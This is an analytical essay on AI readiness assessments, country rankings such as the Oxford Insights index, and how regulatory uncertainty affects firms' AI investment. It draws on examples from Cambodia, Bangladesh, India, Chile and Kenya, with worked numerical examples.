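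The assessment found good progress in online public services and high public trust in digital platforms, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Bangladesh launches national roadmap for ethical, inclusive and rights-based AI development*. The main weaknesses were patchy internet access, little computing power, and inadequate frameworks for data protection and cybersecurity. Jahangir argues in *How ready is Bangladesh for the era of AI?* that these gaps widen as AI systems become more capable. This is plausible for data protection, since a more capable system can infer more from the same leaked records. It is less obvious for skills, because better systems may be easier to use.

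Nine months after the launch, Bangladesh was still developing a national AI policy for 2026–2030, according to MEA Tech Watch's *World Bank* (2026), an August article on a World Bank report. One proposal was a National Data Governance Authority to oversee AI and the use of data. That would address one of the weaknesses UNESCO identified, but it doesn't show that UNESCO inspired the proposal. The delay is hard to interpret because the interim government that launched UNESCO's report was due to hand over to an elected one in early 2026.

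The same article describes a test of a real system that used mobile phone data to find households entitled to social protection. The system correctly identified only 32% of the eligible families, and only 45% of the households surveyed thought the method was fair. High trust in digital platforms in general evidently doesn't guarantee trust in an AI system that decides who gets help. A national questionnaire is unlikely to reveal that a system misses most eligible families. To find that out, a ministry has to compare the system's choices with a reliable list of eligible families, which it can do even without a national AI policy.

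### India, Jamaica and Chile

India's technology ministry issued voluntary AI governance guidelines in November 2025, three months before UNESCO released its report on the country at the AI summit in New Delhi. The published report cannot have caused the guidelines, but consultations for it were under way by mid-2025 and could have influenced them.

The guidelines also clearly show a government choosing to rely on existing law. They conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because regulators can apply current statutes and amend them where they find gaps. India has many lawyers, engineers and regulators, so a lack of people able to draft a law does not convincingly explain the absence of one. Such a choice is easier to identify in India than in most countries because the government published its reasons.

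Jamaica had also begun policy work early. In 2023, the year of UNESCO's report on Chile, its government appointed a national AI task force to recommend a policy, so the government was interested in having one before any assessment of Jamaica had produced results. Jamaica also had a data protection law, which took full effect in December 2023, so its officials, unlike Cambodia's, could start from an enacted statute.

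Chile offers the strongest evidence that an assessment influenced policy. In May 2024, the year after its assessment, the government issued an updated AI policy with an action plan and sent an AI bill to Congress. UNESCO has credited its own recommendations for both. But Chile had already adopted its first AI policy in 2021, before the assessment tool existed. It is also a high-income country by the World Bank's definition, so its experience may not apply to poorer countries with fewer officials.

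| Country | Policy work before the report | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | National policy, 2021 | Updated policy and AI bill, May 2024 |
| Cambodia | Strategy in its second draft | Strategy still a draft in June 2026 |
| Bangladesh | Strategy in 2020, draft policy in 2024 | New policy still in development in August 2026 |
| India | Voluntary guidelines, November 2025 | Report published in February 2026 |

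In all four countries, the government had started working on AI policy before UNESCO published its findings. Only Chile's government is known to have completed a new policy document afterwards.

### Patterns across countries

Across its assessments, UNESCO also found that many countries have unclear rules on sharing data, which can be a problem even where the technology works. Cambodia's national data exchange, which connects government bodies with companies, had handled almost 70 million transactions by the end of 2024, but the government's broader policy on data governance and open data was still a draft. A bank can use such a system to confirm a customer's identity, but a researcher who wants health records to train a diagnostic model has no general rule to follow.

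The other patterns concern skills, research and internet access. For example, UNESCO reports that only 15% of South Africans have basic skills in information and communication technology, that Indonesia spends 0.2% of its national income on research, and that internet access in Kenya is 17% in rural areas and 44% in urban ones. Cambodia's research spending was lower than Indonesia's, at 0.09% of national income in 2022.

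These figures show real obstacles to using AI, but they do little to explain which countries have a policy. Indonesia and Kenya have national strategies despite low research spending and a wide gap between rural and urban areas. South Africa has no national strategy. Its government withdrew a draft policy because it contained false references, not because few citizens have computer skills. Low skills and poor access probably matter more for whether people benefit from AI once a government has adopted a plan.

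The figures are also hard to compare across countries. Cambodia's report uses 2017 data, which put internet use at 40% in towns and 30% in the countryside, a much smaller gap than Kenya's. By 2023 Cambodia's national figure was about 61%, higher than either of those, so the rural gap could since have grown or shrunk. Surveys may also measure "basic skills" differently, for example by whether people can send an email or whether they can use a spreadsheet. UNESCO's examples show that several countries share a kind of problem, but they are too uneven to show which country has it worst.

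### Whether assessments lead to policies

Governments that ask for an assessment tend to want an AI policy already, so they would probably adopt policies more often than others even if UNESCO's reports had no effect.

An invented example shows how misleading a simple comparison could be. Suppose that 30 governments have no AI strategy. UNESCO assesses 10 of them. Another 10 ask for an assessment but have to wait for a donor, and the last 10 never ask. Two years later, the numbers with a strategy are:

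| Group | Governments | With a strategy after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed | 10 | 6 |
| Asked, still waiting | 10 | 5 |
| Never asked | 10 | 1 |

Governments with an assessment were six times as likely to adopt a strategy as those that never asked for one. They were ahead of those still waiting for an assessment by only one country, which could easily be chance. Most of the apparent effect arose because interested governments ask for assessments.

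Governments that have requested an assessment and are still waiting for it could be a better comparison group, because donors pay for assessments in batches and some governments therefore wait for reasons that have little to do with their own plans. A researcher could compare countries assessed early with countries assessed late, choosing ones in the same region that had reached the same stage of drafting when they asked. The comparison would be weaker if donors favoured the governments most likely to succeed, or if UNESCO assessed those governments first. With only a few dozen countries, it could detect a large effect but probably not a small one.

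An assessment could even slow a government down. Officials may hold back a finished draft until the report comes out, or spend months collecting statistics when they could be negotiating with other ministries. Cambodia avoided some of this delay by drafting its strategy during the assessment.

Counting strategies would also miss some of the most useful effects. If Cambodia extended its data protection law to ministries, the number of strategies would stay the same, but the family refused welfare would gain a right to see its records. The change would also be unusually good evidence of UNESCO's influence, because UNESCO specifically asked for it, the earlier draft did not include it, and governments have little reason to take on new duties to the people whose data they hold unless someone asks them to.

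## Country rankings of AI readiness and why they disagree

Between 2024 and 2025, Cambodia rose from 145th to 118th in Oxford Insights' ranking of AI readiness, according to a ministry press release reported by Chea. The government adopted neither its AI strategy nor its data protection law in that time.

The ranking is a readiness index, which combines scores for many features of a country into one number. A country's rank can rise because the country improved, because others got worse or because the compilers changed their method. Oxford Insights changed its method a great deal in 2025. The 2024 edition used 40 indicators to measure how ready governments were to use AI in public services, while the 2025 edition uses 69 to measure how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". The new method may therefore explain some of Cambodia's 27-place change in rank.

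### How Oxford Insights calculates a score

The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025), covers 195 countries. Its indicators come in different units, such as percentages, counts and yes-or-no answers, so they need a common scale before they can be combined. One common method gives the lowest country 0, the highest 100 and the others proportional scores in between. If internet use ranged from 10% to 100% of the population, a country with 55% would score 50. Oxford Insights groups the indicators into 14 dimensions and the dimensions into six pillars, then combines the pillar scores into a total.

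Egypt's communications ministry announced that the country had ranked 51st with 57.5 points, according to Egypt Today's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025*. Those figures are out of date because Oxford Insights found errors in the December 2025 edition of the index and replaced it in January 2026. Egypt now ranks 52nd, with about 59.1 points.

| Pillar | Egypt's score | Weight | Points |
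|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 100.00 | 10% | 10.00 |
| AI infrastructure | 47.71 | 25% | 11.93 |
| Governance | 67.50 | 15% | 10.13 |
| Public sector adoption | 60.07 | 15% | 9.01 |
| Development and diffusion | 47.68 | 25% | 11.92 |
| Resilience | 61.14 | 10% | 6.11 |
| **Total** | | | **59.10** |

Iida and colleagues' report gives the pillar scores but no weights. The weights in the table are reconstructed, and they reproduce the printed totals of 14 countries to within 0.01 of a point. They don't reproduce the printed totals for Australia and New Zealand, but those totals also don't match the two countries' places in the full ranking and are probably left over from the December edition.

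Egypt shares the top score for policy capacity with Australia, Serbia and the United Kingdom, but half of the total depends on infrastructure and the strength of the AI sector, where Egypt scores below 50. If Egypt scored zero for policy capacity and everything else stayed the same, it would have 49.1 points and rank about 72nd. Policy capacity can therefore raise a country by up to 20 places in the middle of the ranking, where scores are close together. Fewer than 0.9 points separate Chile in 50th place from Uruguay in 55th.

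### What a published strategy is worth

Oxford's index has counted national AI strategies since at least its 2021 edition, which had an indicator for whether a country had one or was writing one, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In the 2025 edition, the policy capacity pillar covers a clear national vision for AI, the resources assigned to it and international cooperation. Eleven countries, from Barbados to Venezuela, score exactly 15.5 points on this pillar, which suggests that the researchers work from a short checklist.

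In Africa, the scores closely follow the policy inventories. Eleven countries have a finished strategy or policy according to both the OECD and Shehu and Onunwa, and they score between 49.5 (Ethiopia) and 100 (Egypt). Nigeria, on which the two sources disagree, scores 80.5. Every other African country scores 43 (South Africa) or less. Tunisia scores only 19.5, the same as Botswana, although the OECD dates a Tunisian strategy to 2022.

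South Africa nevertheless ranks 65th in the world and first in sub-Saharan Africa, ahead of Mauritius, Kenya and Nigeria, because it scores well on infrastructure and governance. If it had Egypt's policy score, it would rank about 48th. As with Shehu and Onunwa's scores, a country's rank is a poor guide to whether it has a formal AI policy. Ethiopia, for example, has a strategy but ranks 91st.

A high policy score does not guarantee a high score for public sector adoption. Uganda scores 12 for policy capacity and 71 for public sector adoption, while Algeria scores 66 and 26. But the adoption score includes digital policy and online service delivery, so it doesn't show how many public offices use AI.

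### Missing data and the January correction

Many poor countries lack figures for some of the indicators. In the 2024 edition, Oxford Insights usually filled a gap with the average of countries in the same region and income group, according to *Data Critique*, a commentary hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles. If a country had no figure for digital skills and its peers averaged 40, it would get 40. This avoids giving the country a zero, but it hides any difference between the country and its peers. A government that had trained thousands of programmers without publishing statistics would get no credit for training them.

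The 2024 edition also left out seven countries, including Tuvalu, Nauru and North Korea, because they had data for fewer than half of the indicators. All seven appear in the 2025 ranking, so either much more data became available or Oxford Insights relaxed its rule. Tuvalu is now 169th, ahead of Sudan at 186th, but that comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how many of Tuvalu's figures are estimates.

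The January correction shows roughly how far a rank can move when nothing in the country has changed. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported that the Philippines ranked 49th in December, up seven places on the year before. The corrected edition puts it 43rd. Indonesia fell from 42nd to 46th and Taiwan from 26th to 31st. Egypt's score rose by more than a point, but the country fell one place overall and slipped from third to fourth in the Arab world, behind Bahrain. When ministers celebrate a rise of three or four places, that rise may be the result of a similar error.

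Iida and colleagues think that China probably ranks too low at 8th because outsiders have little access to information about its government's use of AI. That lack of access also makes this kind of error harder to correct.

### Four indices with different purposes

Oxford's index is one of several, and they measure different things. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) divides them into indices of AI development and adoption, including those of Oxford and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and indices of governance and responsibility, including the Global Index on Responsible AI. A few, such as Stanford's AI Index Report, cover both.

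| Index | What it assesses | Countries | Age of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights, 2025 edition | Whether a government can use and promote AI for the public's benefit | 195 | Corrected edition of January 2026 |
| IMF AI Preparedness Index | Whether an economy and its workers are prepared for AI | 174 | Scores for 2023 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, second edition | Whether a state governs AI in line with human rights | 135 | November 2023 to September 2025 |
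| AGILE Index 2025 | How well a country can govern AI | 40 | 2025 edition |

The age of the data matters for countries that have only recently adopted a policy. According to the OECD's dates, nine of the 17 African countries with a strategy adopted it in 2024 or 2025, so those strategies cannot have affected the IMF's 2023 scores.

How each index weights its components matters even more. The policy pillar makes up 60% of the score in the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), six times the apparent weight of policy capacity in Oxford's index. A country with fast internet, skilled engineers and no AI policy can therefore do fairly well in Oxford's ranking and badly in the Global Index, though the Global Index can still give it some credit for government projects that have no policy behind them. The Global Index also deducts points where there is credible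 evidence that a government uses AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk to people's rights. Few measures of readiness allow for a government to lose points by using AI.

The average score in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is only about 35 out of 100. According to its foreword, 126 of 135 governments have some commitment to responsible AI, but only 39 protect workers from AI-related harms and 28 have an independent oversight body. An index that only checked for a commitment would place almost every country near the top.

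The AGILE Index covers only 40 countries, up from 14 in its first edition in 2024. Its 43 indicators draw on sources including policy documents, research output and governance practices. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that it measures a country's capacity to govern AI rather than the content and legal force of its policies. Because it covers so few countries, it provides little information about those without a policy.

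### What the correlations mean

In the working paper *Are we ready for AI?*, the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati (2025) first compared five indices: those of Oxford and the IMF, Stanford's "vibrancy" tool, the OECD's digital index, and an index by the British media company Tortoise that emphasises business and investment. The average correlation between them was 0.47, and it fell to 0.33 when he added AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI. The correlation between Oxford and the IMF, however, was 0.93.

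A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. For each country, one takes the distance from the average on both indices, x and y, and then calculates

r = sum of (x × y) ÷ √(sum of x² × sum of y²)

The correlation between two indices is 1 if their scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship and −1 if they lie on a falling line. Its square is the share of the variation in one index that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. A more intuitive measure is how often the two indices put a pair of countries in the same order. The figures below assume that the scores follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution.

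| Correlation | Variation accounted for | Pairs of countries in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 86% | 88% |
| 0.47 | 22% | 66% |
| 0.33 | 11% | 61% |
| 0 | 0% | 50% |

Levy Yeyati compares the weakest correlations to flipping a coin. The comparison is fair for the Tortoise and OECD indices, which have a correlation of 0.05. The average correlation of 0.47 is well above chance, but rankings that agree only that much would still be a poor basis for deciding which of two countries should get a grant.

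The three figures are compatible because the averages cover different sets of pairs. Five indices form 10 pairs, and seven form 21. For the average to fall from 0.47 to 0.33, the 11 new pairs must average only about 0.20. The average fell because Levy Yeyati added two indices that measure governance, one of which covers few countries, and not because the original five agreed any less.

Low coverage can itself reduce a correlation. Suppose two indices score six countries, three poor and three rich:

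| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First index | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Second index | 25 | 30 | 35 | 80 | 70 | 75 |

Across all six countries the correlation is 0.97, because both indices separate rich countries from poor ones. Among D, E and F alone, the same scores give a correlation of −0.5. Stanford's tool covers 36 countries, AGILE 40 and the OECD's index 44, many of them rich, so they mostly compare countries like D, E and F. This may partly explain the correlation of −0.44 between Stanford's tool and the Global Index on Responsible AI. Oxford and the IMF both cover most of the world, so a high correlation between their indices is more likely.

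Ranks are also misleading because the rankings cover different numbers of countries. In Levy Yeyati's data, India is 4th in Stanford's ranking, 34th of 40 in AGILE and 65th of 174 in the IMF's. Its AGILE rank is near the bottom, while its IMF rank is in the top two fifths. Levy Yeyati measures disagreement as the gap between a country's best and worst rank, without adjusting for the length of each list.

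Indices also agree more when they measure the same thing. The governance scores in the Global Index on Responsible AI have a correlation of 0.79 with Oxford's scores for governance and ethics, and 0.78 with the IMF's for regulation and ethics. Levy Yeyati argues that differences in subject cannot fully explain the disagreement, because even scores for innovation and research have an average correlation of only 0.58. Some disagreement does remain, but 0.58 is still higher than 0.47 or 0.33.

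The agreement between the Oxford and IMF rankings is limited evidence that they measure AI readiness, because both sets of scores rise with national income. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, doubling income per person is associated with about five more points in either index. Two rankings that mostly measured general development would agree closely even if neither measured anything specific to AI. Indices also share sources, and Oxford's 2024 edition used the Global Index on Responsible AI as one of its inputs.

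The 0.93 may not apply to the current Oxford index either, because Levy Yeyati used the three-pillar edition by Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues (2023), *Government AI Readiness Index 2023*. His data also need some caution. One of his regional comparisons lists 58 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean and 306 elsewhere, far more than exist, so it must count some countries more than once.

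### Do governments "invest for the index"?

Levy Yeyati's more serious criticism is that rankings distort policy. Governments "invest for the index" when they publish glossy strategies, chase patents or set up showcase institutions to earn points, while work that would help more people goes unfunded. He says the United Arab Emirates created high-profile AI institutions and recruited foreign talent partly to rise in the rankings. Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI includes a target of reaching the world's top 15 in AI, and the country is 15th in Oxford's corrected ranking.

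Oxford's index gives governments an incentive to write AI policy. A country that raised its policy capacity score from 0 to 100 would gain ten points in the overall index. To gain as much from infrastructure, Kenya would have to raise its score there from 39 to 79, above China's. Writing a strategy and joining a few international agreements costs far less, although a government also has to commit some resources to get full marks.

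There is much less evidence that governments act on this incentive. Saudi Arabia's target shows that its officials care about rankings, but the country has also put large sums into computing and AI companies, which it might have done regardless of rankings. The evidence from Latin America, which Levy Yeyati himself calls anecdotal, is that several countries have published strategies, often in English, with hardly any money to carry them out. They may have wanted a better score from Oxford, to attract foreign investors, or to have a strategy in place before they could afford to carry it out. Better evidence would be a rush of new strategies just before an index's cut-off date, followed by little spending, or internal documents that justify a strategy by its effect on the ranking.

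Defenders of rankings usually argue that they get ministers' attention. Egypt's communications minister, Amr Talaat, credited his government's efforts for the country's rise, and Cambodia's ministry took only weeks to publicise its country's rise of 27 places. A minister who wants credit for a good rank may find it easier to ask the finance ministry for money, and one whose country has fallen behind a neighbour may have to explain why. UNESCO gave up this pressure by choosing not to rank countries in its readiness assessments.

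But both announcements were about good news, and neither shows that the ranking changed a budget or a law.

Oxford Insights is a consultancy, so it also has a commercial interest in ministers' attention. Its chief executive writes in the index that the firm has supported many governments in their work on AI. The firm invites governments to send evidence for the next edition, which can correct mistakes but favours ministries with the staff to prepare a submission. None of this shows that clients get better scores, but a government that cites its rank as independent praise should say whether it has employed the firm.

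### Country studies without a world ranking

Some assessments do not rank countries against each other. The AI Landscape Assessment (AILA) of the UN Development Programme (UNDP) studies one country at a time and can score its stage of development. Montenegro scored 2.4 out of 5. The International Telecommunication Union released its own readiness framework in January 2026. Like UNESCO's assessment, both are meant to help a government decide what to do next.

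Montenegro is 100th in Oxford's ranking, with about 40 points out of 100, but that result and its score of 2.4 out of 5 can't be converted into each other. A score of 2.4 is 48% of the maximum if the scale starts at 0, but only 35% of the way up if it starts at 1. A five-point score is most useful if the assessors define each stage in advance, for example by specifying what a country must do to move from 2 to 3, so that the government can use the definitions as a list of tasks.

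A country study can also examine things that are hard to rank. Robert Opp, UNDP's chief digital officer, writes in the foreword to Adams and colleagues' report that AI enters governments through many separate purchases and software updates, often outside any formal framework, and rarely through one national decision. Assessors who spend months in a country can ask a health ministry what its new software does and who approved it, while an index of 195 countries has to rely mostly on public information.

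As a compromise, Levy Yeyati proposes two indexes. A standard composite index would compare countries, and an "adaptive" index would let each government choose modules that suit its aims, such as innovation or social inclusion, without ranking the results. Lenders would not make finance conditional on the results. This would reduce the reward for polished documents, but a government could still choose modules on which it scores well. He suggests consulting business and civil society on the choice, which would help only if they could overrule the government.

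### Is readiness a policy choice?

The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* argues that readiness doesn't simply follow wealth and that governments can do a good deal about their rank. Its author, the economist Pierre Mandon, compared the IMF's 2023 readiness scores with a measure of economic complexity, based on how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research are. He fitted a line to predict the AI score at each level of complexity, then looked for countries that scored well above it and also passed a threshold for their income group.

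Mandon found 24 such "overperformers". Ten are high-income and seven are upper-middle-income, including China, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Six are lower-middle-income (Ghana, India, Morocco, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Vietnam), and only Rwanda is low-income. In every income group, the overperformers stood out most on regulation and ethics, even after Mandon allowed for complexity. He advises governments to work on governance, such as a small AI office and a privacy law, before infrastructure.

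Regulation and ethics is one of the four pillars of the IMF score, so a higher regulation score raises a country's total by definition. If the pillars count equally and two otherwise identical countries differ by 20 points on regulation, the higher scorer's total is five points higher, which makes it more likely to be an overperformer. This would be true even if its laws had no effect on skills, infrastructure or the use of AI.

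The finding is not completely circular, because the extra points could have come mainly from infrastructure or skills but didn't. A simple explanation, though, is that complexity predicts those two pillars well, since a country with sophisticated exports and research probably already has good networks and universities. Complexity may predict regulation less well, in which case countries would differ most in regulation from their expected scores.

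The pillar is also a poor measure of formal AI policy. The OECD lists no national AI strategy for Morocco, and Sri Lanka formalised its plans only in 2024, a year after the scores. Yet both countries overperform. If policy explains their results, general law and competent administration are more likely causes than formal AI policy. That would support improving existing institutions, which is part of Mandon's advice, but not the idea that a country needs an AI strategy to be ready.

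Mandon's line also weights countries by population. India counts for about 100 times as much as Rwanda, so the standard that Rwanda has to beat depends heavily on India and China. In any comparison of this kind, some countries will also be above the line because of errors in the data. If the same countries overperformed in several years, error would be a less likely explanation.

A fairer test would leave regulation out of the score. Researchers could recalculate the expected result from infrastructure, skills and innovation alone, then check whether countries with strong regulation in 2023 improved faster on those three in later years. If so, regulation might be helping, though a capable government could be the cause of both the regulation and the improvement. If not, better regulation would have raised a country's score without making it readier in any other way.

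## How missing rules affect investment: theory and surveys

Economic theory explains more directly than readiness indices how rules could affect the use of AI. Firms often cannot recover what they spend on a new system. If a future rule might make the system useless, a firm may do better to wait for the rule, even if the system would probably be profitable. The lack of an AI policy would then slow adoption by creating regulatory uncertainty, especially where firms have the most to lose.

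### A lender that waits for the rule

Ben Bernanke set out the theory in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980). He assumed that a firm cannot undo an investment and that useful information arrives over time, so the firm can wait to learn more before deciding whether to invest. In the published article, Bernanke (1983) describes a trade-off between the extra returns from investing early and the benefit of better information. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory in a 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*, which treats the chance to invest as an option that a firm can use now or keep for later.

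Suppose a lender can buy an AI credit-scoring system for $100,000. The system is worth $130,000 if it stays legal and $20,000 if the government bans it. The chance of a ban is 20%, and the government will announce its decision in a year. The lender uses a 10% annual discount rate, so it divides next year's profit by 1.1.

- **Investing now:** 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 20 − 100 = 8
- **Waiting a year:** 0.8 × (130 − 100) ÷ 1.1 = 21.8

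Investing now has a positive expected profit, but waiting is worth almost three times as much because a lender that hasn't bought anything loses nothing if the ban comes.

Bernanke's rule gives the same answer. A firm should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability of a mistake multiplied by its size. Here a mistake has a 20% probability and costs 80, so its expected cost is 16. Delay costs only 2.2, because it reduces the expected profit from 24 to 21.8. The difference between these two costs, 13.8, equals the gap between waiting and investing now.

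A small risk is enough to cause a delay. With these figures, the lender should wait whenever the chance of a ban is above about 3.3%. Good news affects the decision much less than bad news, because a lender that waits can still buy the system if the news is good. At a 20% risk of a ban, a legal system would have to be worth more than 320, rather than 130, for the lender to invest at once.

Now suppose the government has already passed a law that allows the system but requires tests and records costing 10. The lender makes 20 if it invests now and 18.2 if it delays, so it invests now. But it was slightly better off when the rules were uncertain, because waiting was then worth 21.8. A lender could therefore lobby against the law and still invest a year sooner because of it, so firms' opinions of a rule do not reliably show how it affects their investment.

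Uncertainty can cause a delay even if nobody expects a ban. In one of Bernanke's examples, investors hold back because they don't know how long an oil cartel will last, although machines that use a lot of energy and machines that save it would both earn something. A lender might face a similar choice between an opaque model and one that can explain its decisions:

| | No duty to explain (50%) | Duty to explain (50%) | Expected profit now |
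|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model, cost 100 | Worth 140 | Worth 102 | 21 |
| Explainable model, cost 100 | Worth 115 | Worth 115 | 15 |

Both models make a profit under either rule. But a lender that waits until the rule is known can choose the more profitable model, for an average profit of 27.5, or 25 after discounting. That is more than it can expect from adopting either model today.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, concluded that stable and credible policy is important for governments that want more investment. According to Gibson (2026), in *AI governance in Africa must reflect the continent’s realities*, the mobile operator Vodacom and the law firm Bowmans similarly argue that companies would have more certainty if African governments agreed on principles, terms and risk categories for AI, as the two firms want. Such an agreement would help Vodacom,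 which has businesses in several African countries, more than a lender that works in only one.

### Costly projects and cheap subscriptions

A firm has less reason to wait if it can stop paying. Suppose the lender rents an AI writing assistant for 2 a month and gains 2.6 a month from it. If the government bans the assistant, the lender cancels and loses at most one month's fee. A 20% chance of losing 2 costs 0.4 on average, while waiting a year would give up twelve monthly profits of 0.6, or 7.2 in total, so the lender should subscribe now.

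The theory therefore predicts different effects for different kinds of spending:

| Spending | Loss if a rule forbids the use | Predicted effect of missing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscription | A month's fee | Almost none |
| Scoring service from a supplier | Set-up costs, staff training and any minimum contract | Some delay |
| Scoring model that a lender builds itself | Most of the development cost | Long delay |
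| Data centre | Little, if other customers can use the computers | Depends more on power, tax and data rules |

A country without AI rules could have many people using foreign chatbots and few firms building their own systems. Kenya partly fits this pattern. allAfrica's *From Ai Pilots to Profits* reports that only 11.3% of Kenyan organisations in a 2025 survey were pursuing in-house AI development. The rest used suppliers' products, AI inside other business software or a mixture. But building a system also takes money and engineers, so uncertainty about rules may not be the reason so few were doing it.

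A subscription can also cause harm that continues after the firm cancels it. If an employee pastes customers' records into a public chatbot, cancelling the account does not bring the records back, and the firm may be liable under existing data protection law. A firm that considered this would be more cautious than the example suggests, but an employee using a free tool may not consider it.

Regardless of regulation, firms have a reason to delay AI projects, because the technology may soon be better and cheaper. Bernanke suggested applying his theory to a firm facing the same choice about when to buy a computer. AI prices have fallen much faster than most computer prices. The cost of processing a million tokens, or pieces of words, with a model as capable as the first ChatGPT model fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report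 2026* (2026). A postponed project in a country without an AI law is therefore weak evidence that the missing law caused the delay.

### When the absence of rules amounts to permission

The opposing view is that firms treat a missing rule as permission to launch a system, and that an AI law would only add costs and delays. The theory of waiting supports this view under certain conditions. The table below starts with the original example and then changes it in five ways.

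| Condition | Investing now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 21.8 |
| No news about the rule is coming | 8 | 7.3 |
| A rival's head start cuts next year's value from 130 to 105 | 8 | 3.6 |
| A ban would exempt systems already in use | 30 | 21.8 |
| Regulators would enforce only one ban in ten | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| The decision is five years away, and the system would recover 90 even if banned | 22 | 14.9 |

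In every row but the first, the lender invests now. When no news is coming, the lender learns nothing by waiting and only postpones the expected profit of 8. Bernanke likewise argues that uncertainty does not affect the decision to invest if nobody expects it to be resolved soon. An exemption for existing systems also gives the lender a reason to invest before new rules take effect.

A pending law may therefore delay investment more than having no law planned. Nigerian officials and reporters have repeatedly described an AI law as weeks or months away. A lender that believed them each time could have kept waiting for more than a year, while one that had stopped believing them would have had less reason to wait. A national strategy that promises a law within two years could also slow investment if it does not indicate what the law will require. A country with no AI policy can have more predictable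 rules, under its banking and data protection laws, than a country with a formal one.

The conditions under which missing rules act as permission to invest plausibly hold in many poorer countries, where enforcement is weak and new AI laws are often far off. They apply less well to a commercial bank, because it needs a licence and its supervisor can object to a model under existing law. Faster adoption also isn't always good for the public, because a lender considers what it would lose if its model were banned, but not what creditworthy borrowers lose when the model wrongly refuses them.

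The World Bank writes that clear rules give businesses confidence but that overregulation would hamper innovation. It advises starting with voluntary industry standards and existing law, then filling the gaps. This could reduce uncertainty sooner than a new statute would, provided regulators explain how they will apply existing law to AI.

### How many organisations use AI without rules

The Kenya National Chamber of Commerce and Industry and Akili AI, a company based in the UK and Nairobi, published a survey of Kenyan organisations in November 2026. They found that 99% used AI in some form, according to allAfrica's *Four in Five Kenyan Organisations Surveyed Have No One Formally Responsible* (2026). Three in four had no formal AI policy of their own, and four in five had nobody responsible for AI risks. Much of the adoption came from employees using free public tools, as the theory predicts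 for spending that is easy to stop. But four in ten organisations used AI in core processes or in decisions that affect customers, including credit and insurance claims.

The 99% figure comes from 214 responses collected in October 2026 at two events, a commerce summit that the chamber hosted and a cybersecurity summit run by the telecoms company Safaricom. It is not a national rate, because people who attend such events are more likely than other businesspeople to work with technology. "Some form" of AI is also a broad criterion, since ordinary office software now contains AI features. Akili's founder said that most business leaders guess they have 15 to 20 applications using AI but usually have 50 to 100.

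Akili also has a commercial interest in the results. It launched AI readiness and governance tools for African companies in May 2026, according to HapaKenya's *Akili AI launches free AI readiness tool* (2026), and a finding that most companies lack an AI policy helps to sell these tools. The finding may still be true, but a survey from a source without this interest would be stronger evidence.

An internal policy is also different from a national one. Kenya adopted a national AI strategy in 2025, but it does not require these organisations to write their own policies, and most still had none a year later.

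Another Kenyan survey, by the software company Zoho, covered 301 business professionals and found that a similarly high share of organisations, 96%, had begun using or introducing AI (Wanyoike, 2025, *AI adoption in Kenya*). Zoho sells business software with AI features, so it too has an interest in showing that AI is already normal.

Surveys with more clearly defined samples give much lower figures. In June 2025 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private business, surveyed over 2,200 companies in more than 85 countries. The World Bank's *How AI travels* reports that about 40% used AI. These companies had backing from the IFC or investment funds in its portfolio, so they probably had better access to money and advice than most firms in the same countries.

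The IFC found that 64% of digital companies used AI, compared with 16% of other companies. Only 10% of firms founded before 2000 used it, while more than half of those founded after 2015 did. Companies in the same country face the same national AI policy, so policy alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps. A software company can add a chatbot to its website in a few days, while a factory may have to buy sensors and retrain its staff first.

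### Regulation compared with skills, cost and power

Firms mainly give lack of knowledge and high costs as their reasons for not adopting AI, according to the World Bank. Its press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), lists gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality as the main threats to developing countries' progress. Institutional quality is much broader than AI policy, since it includes courts and competent regulators as well as rules.

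The most useful survey for testing the theory is the Central Bank of Kenya's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence in the Banking Sector*. In March 2025 the central bank surveyed 125 institutions: 37 commercial banks, a mortgage company, 14 microfinance banks, 70 digital lenders and three credit bureaus. Half of them used AI. The central bank asked about eight difficulties in adopting AI, and three stood out.

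| Difficulty | Commercial banks | Microfinance banks | Digital lenders | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of skills | 52% | 25% | 47% | 46% |
| High costs or limited resources | 52% | 25% | 47% | 46% |
| Governance and regulatory compliance | 52% | 38% | 37% | 43% |

Regulation came a close third. The percentages fit a base of the 63 institutions that already used AI (25 banks, 8 microfinance banks and 30 digital lenders). On that base, 29 institutions cited skills, 29 cited cost and 27 cited governance and compliance, a difference too small to rank them with confidence.

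Commercial banks cited regulation more often than digital lenders did. The figures work out at 13 of 25 banks and 11 of 30 digital lenders, so the gap could easily be chance. It does fit the theory, since a bank has a valuable licence to lose and a supervisor that examines it closely.

Institutions that did not use AI mainly cited cost and a lack of skills as obstacles. This counts against the idea that missing rules were the main obstacle, because institutions waiting for rules should be among the non-users. The institutions that complained most about compliance had already adopted AI. Some may have discovered compliance problems only after they started using it, when auditors or lawyers asked how a model worked.

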